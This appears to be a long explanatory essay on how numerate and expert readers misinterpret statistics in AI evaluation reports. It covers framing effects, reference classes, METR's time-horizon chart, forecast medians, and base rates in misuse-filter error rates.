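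Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave problems of this kind to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*. Both groups showed the reversal, and the accountants were no more resistant when the problem was about business. The researchers did not test the accountants' numeracy, relying instead on earlier evidence that the profession scores highly. They gave everyone the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the highest scorers still showed robust framing effects.

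One objection is that the two versions are not equivalent, because "200 saved" could mean "at least 200". Reyna and colleagues told their participants that all the numbers were exact, and they cite research in which people who read the versions as equivalent still reversed their choices. They also point to experiments that deleted the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved. Deleting it doesn't change the expected value, but people often became indifferent between the options. This strongly supports the idea that the contrast between some and none matters in these choices.

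The accountants' results are harder to reconcile with theories in which deliberation simply corrects intuition than with Peters's own account. Peters and Levin had already predicted that numeracy would make little difference to the full choice, and they found at most a slight one. But the more and less numerate students seemed to reach their choices differently. The more numerate students' choices followed almost entirely from how attractive they found each option separately, while the wording had a large additional effect on the less numerate students' choices.

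Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018) acknowledge in *The loss‐bet paradox* that the two theories predict the same behaviour for the $9 bet. The theories differ on whether numerate people deliberately compare $9 with 5 cents or see at once, from long experience with numbers, that $9 is far larger.

To help readers, Peters recommends showing only the most important figures and making them easier to evaluate, while fuzzy-trace theory puts more emphasis on telling readers what the figures mean. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) tested the second idea with 205 online workers, who used an automated tool for detecting coordinated misinformation campaigns. The tool might report that the most active 10% of accounts had made 52.37% of the posts sharing an article. The gist is that this share is suspiciously high.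 Participants who received the gist were better at identifying suspect links than those who received the same information as exact metrics, and the benefit did not depend on their numeracy.

Of all these experiments, this one is the most like reading an AI evaluation. But a reader who sees "suspiciously high" also gets the writer's interpretation, and the writer of a risk report usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

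### When numerate readers make too much of a number

With the $9 bet, skill with numbers leads to a worse judgement, and professional experience does not seem to prevent this. Peters and colleagues tried the bet on 58 accountants with an average of more than 32 years in the field. The accountants rated the version with the 5-cent loss 10.5 on average and the better version, which had no loss, 7.4, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Eighty actuaries, whose job is to price risks, also preferred the worse bet. Some of the actuaries who saw the version without a loss asked what the bet would cost to play, as if they were looking for something to compare the $9 with.

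A further experiment with 605 people online suggests that the effect comes from a habit of comparing numbers. Printing the $9 or the 5 cents in larger type did not produce the effect in less numerate people. Asking participants how much bigger the $9 was than the 5 cents raised the ratings given by both more and less numerate people, so the less numerate could make the comparison but had not thought to.

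A developer could exploit this habit, even by accident. If the invented report compared the filter's 90% with 12% for a crude keyword filter that nobody would use, a numerate director might be more impressed than a colleague who skipped the numbers. No study has tested this with AI evaluations, but research on the bets suggests that directors may judge a filter more accurately when they see it next to the realistic alternatives. In earlier experiments that Peters and colleagues describe, people who saw both bets side by side rated the one without the loss as more attractive.

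### Figures that conflict with a reader's politics

Numerate people may also use their skill to avoid unwelcome conclusions. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave Americans a table of results from an invented study, which was about a skin cream for rashes for some participants and a gun ban for others. The table below shows the kind of figures used in this task, taken from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*.

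| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants do not see the last column and have to work out the comparison themselves. A common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime, which is denominator neglect again. The correct comparison favours gun control, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities that had it. The experimenters can make the same numbers support either side by swapping the labels.

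Kahan and colleagues found that highly numerate people did much better than others on the skin-cream version. On the gun control version, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. Political disagreement about what the table meant was therefore greatest among the most numerate. If this were generally true, having more numerate officials would not protect against biased readings of a controversial result.

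Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) is one of the mixed results, and *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* is one of the failures. In the COVID-19 study, 1,114 participants read tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every version, so there was no political bias for numeracy to increase.

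Kahan disputed the early failures. *Dan Kahan tells this story* (Gelman, 2018) reproduces an email in which Kahan told one team that their study differed from his in critical respects, including the number of participants and how much they varied in numeracy and ideology. The objection was fair because a small study, or one whose participants are much alike, could easily miss the effect.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own test to address it. They preregistered their plan and recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,355 US adults, twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors confirmed to them that the panel was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

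More numerate people read the table more accurately whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. The coefficient for numeracy was 0.111 when it did and 0.110 when it did not. On gun control, political bias appeared in the less numerate half of the sample but not in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original study's pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been chance.

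Participants were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political side, and the gap was about 8 points after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs about the topic. The evidence so far suggests that numeracy helps people read unwelcome data but does not remove the bias. These experiments all concern political loyalties. A director who stands to gain from a product's release has a different motive for misreading a failure rate, and it is unknown whether numeracy would help as much in that case.

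## Percentages whose reference class is unclear

Many published percentages come without a reference class, so even a numerate reader has to guess what they are percentages of. If a report gives an AI model "a 5% chance of failure", this might mean that the model always fails on 5% of tasks, that it fails any given task on 5% of attempts, or that 5% of customers will see a failure this year. Because the phrase seems complete, readers may assume a reference class (tasks, attempts or customers) without noticing, and two readers can agree on the number while disagreeing about what it means.

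### What a 30% chance of rain is 30% of

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Each person chose the best and the worst of three readings: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. Under the other two readings, it will certainly rain, and only where or for how long is uncertain.

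About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days reading. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular choice was the time reading. Europeans also most often picked the days reading as the worst of the three, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd". When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

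Most people restated the number correctly, for instance as a 3 in 10 chance or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain, so arithmetic does not seem to have been the problem. The researchers did not measure numeracy, so they could not check whether more numerate people chose better. But being able to convert 30% into 3 in 10 does not help someone decide whether the ten things are days, hours or districts.

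Familiarity did not help much either. The mass media had reported rain probabilities since 1965 in New York and since 1975 in Amsterdam, but did not report them at all in Athens. Apart from New York, which scored high, the cities with longer exposure did no better. Among individuals, the share of life spent hearing such forecasts correlated only weakly (0.2) with choosing the days reading. Official explanations sometimes made things worse. The Dutch meteorological institute's website paired a 30–70% chance with rain "in some places", which suggests the region reading.

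The share of people who misunderstand a rain forecast depends heavily on how researchers ask. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss an older study by Murphy and colleagues (1980), which gave 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, longer and more carefully worded answers to choose from. Only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the region reading, but 56% thought the forecast gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when it gave the chance at any one point. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that psychologist Susan Joslyn found the region and time errors again in a later study of 450 college students. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports that only about half of people understand the forecast correctly. No single error rate can therefore be applied to other settings, but some people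 confused the reference class in every version of the question.

Such a mistake may not change a decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who thought the percentage referred to days, 54% for time and 51% for region. The misunderstanding had larger effects in a medical example they describe, in which a psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Patients seemed more at ease when he instead said that three to five of every ten patients had such a problem.

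The researchers propose adding a sentence that states the reference class, although this study did not test whether that works. An AI evaluator could do the same. Readers could take "The model has a 60% success rate at hacking" to mean that 60% of real companies are vulnerable, or that 60% of would-be hackers would succeed with the model's help. "The model retrieved the hidden file from 120 of the 200 test systems" leaves much less room for such misreadings.

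### Per conversation, per user or per year

With rain, the competing readings at least share a scale. With AI risks, a change of reference class can change the number by a factor of a billion, because a single model may hold an enormous number of conversations. Suppose a developer estimates that its assistant gives seriously dangerous help in 1 in 10 million conversations, and that it holds a billion conversations a year. The expected number of events is:

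1,000,000,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 100 a year

The table applies the same rate to other groups of conversations. The chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance per conversation and *n* is the number of conversations.

| Reference class | Conversations | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
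| One heavy user for a year | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One large employer for a year | 1 million | 0.1 | About 10% |
| The whole service for a year | 1 billion | 100 | Almost 100% |

A user who wants to know whether her next conversation is safe can reasonably rely on the first row, but a regulator needs the last one. If the developer's summary gives only "1 in 10 million", the regulator may read it as the chance that anything goes wrong at all.

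The last column assumes that events are independent, which they may not be. If someone posts a way around the safeguards online, thousands of dangerous conversations could follow within days, after years with none. The expected count does not require independence, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimated rate.

Averaging over all conversations can also hide a weak safeguard, because most people ask an assistant about harmless things like recipes and spreadsheets. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 involves a person seeking dangerous help, and the assistant gives that help in 1 of every 10 million conversations overall. It then helps 1 in 100 of the people who seek it. The safeguard's failure rate is 0.00001% of all conversations, but 1% of those in which someone seeks dangerous help.

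The time period a percentage covers can also be unclear. A constant 1% risk per year comes to 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99^10), so a reader who thinks the 1% covers the whole decade will underestimate the risk almost tenfold. Someone who mistakes a 10% risk per decade for a yearly one will overestimate the risk for the decade as 65%.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Probably the most widely discussed result in AI evaluation has an unusually complicated reference class. It is a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors and AI researchers study the chart closely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On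 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the US senator Bernie Sanders.

Between January 2026 and the chart's latest revision in November, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, it relied mainly on experts' estimates. Each AI model tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

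METR next fits a curve to each model's results. METR gives the equation in terms of logarithms, and it is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the predicted chance of success is 1/2. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any other probability *p*:

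*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, makes a good worked example. METR originally published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At *p* = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/4, so:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

1/*β* = ln(289/27) / ln 4 ≈ 1.71, and *β* ≈ 0.58

With this value, the equation gives a full set of horizons for the same model.

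| Predicted chance of success | Human time for the task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 80% | 27 minutes | Published |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Published |
| 20% | About 52 hours | Extrapolated |

Choosing a different success rate moves the horizon from minutes to days. The horizon is also a poor guide to where a model stops being useful, because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

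The 2-minute figure deserves little trust. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its middle mostly determines its ends. AI models also occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve. At 99%, the equation gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but one of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, says that horizons at that level cannot be fitted without a much larger and better set of tasks. He estimates that each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. The 52-hour figure also deserves little trust, because none of the 228 tasks took a person more than 30 hours.

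These estimates also predate a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, which lowered 80% horizons generally and raised the 50% horizons of recent models. A corrected 95% horizon would therefore probably be longer than 2 minutes. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons remained wide after the correction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, the corrected 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

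### What the 50% is a share of

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the model succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the truth as "somewhere in between". OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

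If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, a manager could run it again after a failure. But for GPT-5, a second attempt would be useless on a third of the tasks. The manager would need to know which third her own task resembled, and she can't learn that from a single horizon.

### Common misreadings

The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, who told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph. The magazine's February 2026 article called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

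One mistake, which METR addresses first in its list of frequently asked questions, is to treat the horizon as the number of hours that a model can run on its own. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A large quantity of easy work does not count as a long task either. For example, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the problems between them.

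Other readers extend the chart to work of every kind. For his critique *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus looked at social media posts about the original study and found none that considered whether a result about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking. He noted that METR's own report did not claim that the result applied more widely. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says people took the study as confirmation that AI capable of replacing most workers would arrive within five years. The Star's version of the newspaper feature on the chart, *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reports that chief executives had radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace entire departments. News reports sometimes leave out the task altogether. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026)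 said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

METR's own research gives reasons not to apply a model's time horizon to all kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in maths were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also warns that its human completion times come from people with little background knowledge of the task, such as a new employee or a freelancer. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore not be able to do what someone with years on a project does in a day.

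The success rate is the easiest part to omit. Faisal (2026) reported METR's November update under a headline that gives no probability, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Lee (2026) explains the chart's uncertainty well in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but even he wrote that Opus 4.6 "can complete" tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. A reader could easily think this means the model reliably completes such tasks, when it would be expected to fail half of them.

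Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on who checks the output. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus writes that a researcher who reviews everything can keep the successes and discard the failures, while a business that sends the output straight to customers might need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. The METR author makes much the same point, and adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated to fix.

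### How precise the figures are

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. These intervals are very wide, so a reader should put little weight on small differences between models.

| Model and estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original estimate | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026, with more tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
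| Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in April 2026 | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |

The intervals widened because there were few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. With so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose contents were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

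The fitting method also produces some odd results. METR's analysts recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical record was strictly better than the real one, yet the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

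METR published a new version, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal, citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. Progress was weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

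The doubling time also needs a reference class, because it depends on which models METR includes. In the January figures, it was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. "Every seven months" and "every four months" can therefore both be correct. Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to the original chart, but METR's figure at that time was seven months.

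### Criticism and defence of the chart

Critics argue that the chart would mislead even a reader who understood it perfectly. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin contends that METR tested models on contrived tasks and timed a very small, biased sample of people. He supports the first claim with METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other people or AI systems, few require careful use of limited resources, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

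OpenAI's data suggest that a success rate depends heavily on which tasks it covers. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the company's best model had about the same success rate on tasks that would take a person a working week, which is ten to twenty times as long. Success also varied with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

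In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Projections based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap arises because specialists inside a company work much faster than the outsiders METR timed, but Naam puts that difference at up to tenfold, so it cannot explain the whole gap. A director who wants to know how much of her company's work a model could take over would learn more from a trial on that work than from the chart.

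METR's author defends the chart as a measure of change over time. He says he does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks the growth rate was always the important result, and that a factor-of-two error in any one model barely affects it because horizons range from seconds to hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, supports him. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out a bias from METR possibly having given the harder tasks to stronger people.

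Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, also accept the exponential growth, but they caution that equal steps on the chart do not always represent equal progress. They fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The long-run trend is the best-supported finding on the chart, but it is the least useful for deciding what to delegate to a particular model.

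### Forecast years and the conditions attached to them

Many readers want a date from the chart. According to METR, the original trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The latest horizon is about a working week, so reaching a month would take about two more doublings, or around seven months at the current pace. If the trend holds, 2030 now looks several years too late. The new date would still apply only to software and research tasks at a 50% success rate, and a reader who forgets this might think AI will then be able to do anyone's job for a month.

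Forecasts based on people's judgement often report a median year. For a single forecaster, this is usually the year by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake it for the year in which she expects the event. A forecaster whose median is 2050 might also see a 10% chance that the event happens by 2032 and a 25% chance that it does not happen before 2080. An official who must prepare for early arrival needs the 10% figure more than the median.

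A panel's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. "The median expert said 2050" means that about half the experts gave that year or an earlier one. The median does not show how far apart the answers were, so a panel that agrees closely on 2050 can have the same median as one whose answers range from 2030 to 2090.

A condition can change the meaning even more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts of when AI might beat 90th-percentile professionals, those who outperform 90% of their peers, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate.

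If a briefing drops "assuming that this happens in this century", the forecast sounds more confident than it was. The reference class has shrunk to the futures in which the milestone arrives by 2100. To find the chance in all possible futures, a reader has to multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(by 2050, given that it happens this century) × P(it happens this century)

If a forecaster's conditional median is 2050, the first term is 50%. The table uses invented percentages to show how her overall forecast then depends on the second term.

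| Chance that it happens this century | Overall chance by 2050 | Year by which it is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 80% | 40% | Later than 2050 |
| 60% | 30% | Much later than 2050 |
| 40% | 20% | None before 2100 |

In the last row, the forecaster thinks the milestone will probably not arrive this century, but a newspaper could still report her as saying "2050".

Summaries can also leave out the event being forecast. "In every mainly non-physical occupation" is a demanding standard, because one profession in which people keep their lead is enough to delay it. "Experts expect human-level AI by 2050" omits both this standard and the condition. A date of 2027 in a briefing on METR's trend and a date of 2050 in a briefing on the expert panel could both be right, since the first is for month-long software tasks at a 50% success rate and the second is for top-level performance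 in every mainly non-physical occupation. A minister who sees only the dates may conclude that the specialists are deeply divided.

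## Error rates and rare events

A test for a rare danger has several error rates, each a percentage of a different group of cases. Suppose a developer's misuse filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests sent to its model and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If only 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms, although the filter's error rates may suggest that a flagged request is almost certainly dangerous.

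### Four rates and how they fit together

| Rate | What it is a share of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, also called sensitivity or hit rate | Of the dangerous requests, the share that the filter flags | 99% |
| False positive rate | Of the harmless requests, the share that the filter flags | 1% |
| Base rate | Of all requests, the share that are dangerous | 0.01% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the flagged requests, the share that are dangerous | About 1% |

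A developer can measure the filter's detection rate and false positive rate by running it on requests that staff have already labelled. The base rate depends on who uses the service, and the positive predictive value depends on all three. An official who sees only the first two rates therefore can't judge how likely a flag is to be correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the rates:

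Positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

= (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999)

= 0.000099 / 0.010098 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

The top line is the chance that a request is both dangerous and flagged. The bottom line adds the chance that a request is harmless and flagged, which gives the total chance that a request is flagged.

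Natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined population, give the same answer with less work. Of a million requests, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The filter flags 99 of the dangerous ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

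So 99 of the 10,098 flags are real, which is again about 1%. The counts also make it easier to see that real cases are so rare that wrongly flagging 1% of the other cases produces far more flags than correctly flagging 99% of the real ones.

Not every count is a natural frequency. "99 in every 100 dangerous requests and 1 in every 100 harmless ones" contains no percentages, but it leaves out how many requests of each kind there are, so it helps a reader no more than percentages would.

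### The same filter in the laboratory and in use

With the detection rate and false positive rate held fixed, the meaning of a flag changes enormously with the base rate.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

An evaluator who builds a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests will find that 99% of flagged requests are dangerous. That figure is about 100 times too high for the service, where dangerous requests are much rarer. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a real example from Germany's public health institute. A rapid coronavirus test with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% had a positive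 predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) of 2% when 5 people in 10,000 were infected, and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 were.

Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The misuse filter classifies 99% of the million requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

A filter with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. This one narrows a million requests down to about 10,000 while missing only one dangerous request, and a flagged request is about 98 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. The 9,999 false alarms may be tolerable if a flag only sends the request to a second check, but probably not if it closes the customer's account. Running the flagged requests through a second filter with the same error rates would leave 98 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, if its mistakes were unrelated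 to the first filter's. Two filters trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Why readers swap one rate for another

The most common mistake is to read the detection rate as the positive predictive value, the same kind of swap as in the mushroom question. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. It usually occurs with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

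Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, told 346 American college students about a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. The test detects 90% of babies with the condition and wrongly flags 1% of those without it, and 1% of babies have the condition. The correct chance that a flagged baby has it is 48%. The most common wrong answers repeated numbers from the question, either 90%, which is the detection rate, or 1%, which is both the base rate and the false positive rate. Some students who saw counts made a different mistake and answered "90 out of 10,000". They correctly identified the 90 affected babies the test flags, but divided by all 10,000 babies instead of the 189 who tested positive.

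Medical training does little to prevent errors in interpreting diagnostic probabilities. Hefter and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a breast cancer screening problem wrong. In their own survey, they gave 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students eight diagnostic problems that stated every figure as a percentage. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered incorrectly, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students.

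Participants also rated how certain they were of each answer. Hefter and colleagues combined correctness and certainty into a score from −4 (always wrong and very certain) to +4 (always right and very certain). The average was −0.73, so wrong answers outweighed right ones even after adjusting for certainty. Specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15 and the more junior residents −1.24. With 19 people in one group and 11 in the other, that gap is weak evidence that experience helps, and more analytical doctors may be more likely to reach senior posts. The certainty matters more for AI evaluations than this gap does, because a director who knows she doesn't understand a false positive rate can ask someone, but has no reason to if she is confident in the wrong reading.

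### How much natural frequencies help

Researchers have compared percentages with natural frequencies since the 1990s, mostly using invented medical problems. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early version of the main meta-analysis, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the published 2017 version found average success rates of 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that adding a diagram raised these averages to 26% and 47%.

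A sixfold improvement is large by the standards of this research, but 76% of readers still get the wrong answer, and about half get it wrong even with a diagram. Some reported gains may also be partly due to lenient marking. Pighin (2016) argues that one study accepted answers such as "12 out of 10,000", in which people had divided the correctly detected cases by the whole population. Chapman and Liu's students made the same error.

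Weber and colleagues investigated what the unsuccessful majority were doing. They gave 180 students at a German university, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, and asked them to write down their calculations. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, and all 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 people who are not addicted. Dividing 10 by 200 is enough to find that 5% of the people with needle marks are addicted.

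Almost half of the students who received counts converted them into probabilities before they started. Only 9% of these students reached the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. Among students who received percentages, 53% of those who converted them into counts succeeded, compared with 13% of those who did not. Because the students chose their own method, part of this gap may reflect ability. Weber and colleagues plausibly attribute the habit of converting counts to German schools, which teach probability calculations for years and barely mention natural frequencies. People often stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available, so an official trained in statistics could well convert the counts in an evaluation report into probabilities too.

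### Who gains from them

The benefit seems to be greatest for people who are good with numbers. Chapman and Liu split their students at the median score on the eleven-item numeracy test and compared how many in each half answered correctly. In the car problem, students had to work out how likely a drunk driver is to have an accident.

| Group and problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
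|---|---|---|
| More numerate, prenatal test | 1% | 27% |
| More numerate, car | 7% | 31% |
| Less numerate, prenatal test | 0% | 7% |
| Less numerate, car | 1% | 10% |

The less numerate students improved, but at least nine in ten of them still failed. Chapman and Liu also describe an experiment by Bramwell and colleagues in which natural frequencies helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or their companions. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, a more recent paper on the same kind of test, reports that numeracy and visuospatial ability predicted who succeeded with natural frequencies. Nothing predicted success with percentages, probably because hardly anyone succeeded. Participants rated the two formats as about equally useful, so they had little idea how much natural frequencies were helping them.

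Researchers often find the reverse of this pattern with simpler figures. Chapman and Liu contrast it with an experiment on choosing a hospital, in which an easier way of writing the ratio of nurses to patients helped less numerate people more. Anyone who understood that ratio had the answer, whereas the prenatal problem required people to understand three figures, pick out the right ones and calculate. If this explains the difference, an evaluator could help less numerate readers most by doing the calculation and printing "99 of 10,098 flags were real".

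There is no fixed level of numeracy below which natural frequencies stop working. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which schoolchildren saw the counts as arrays of small icons. Most fourth graders found the exact answer, and so did most of the children with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with arithmetic. The adults who failed with written counts might therefore have succeeded with a better display.

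### The dispute over why they work

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who began this line of research in 1995, argued that the human mind is adapted to counts because people encountered events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. They also argued that counts require fewer calculations. Their argument is part of a wider view called ecological rationality, which holds that people reason well when information comes in a form that suits the mind.

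Their critics hold a "nested sets" view, in which counts help only because they make it obvious which group is part of which. The 99 real flags are visibly part of the 10,098 flags, which are part of the million requests. Any format that makes this structure equally clear should work just as well, even without counts.

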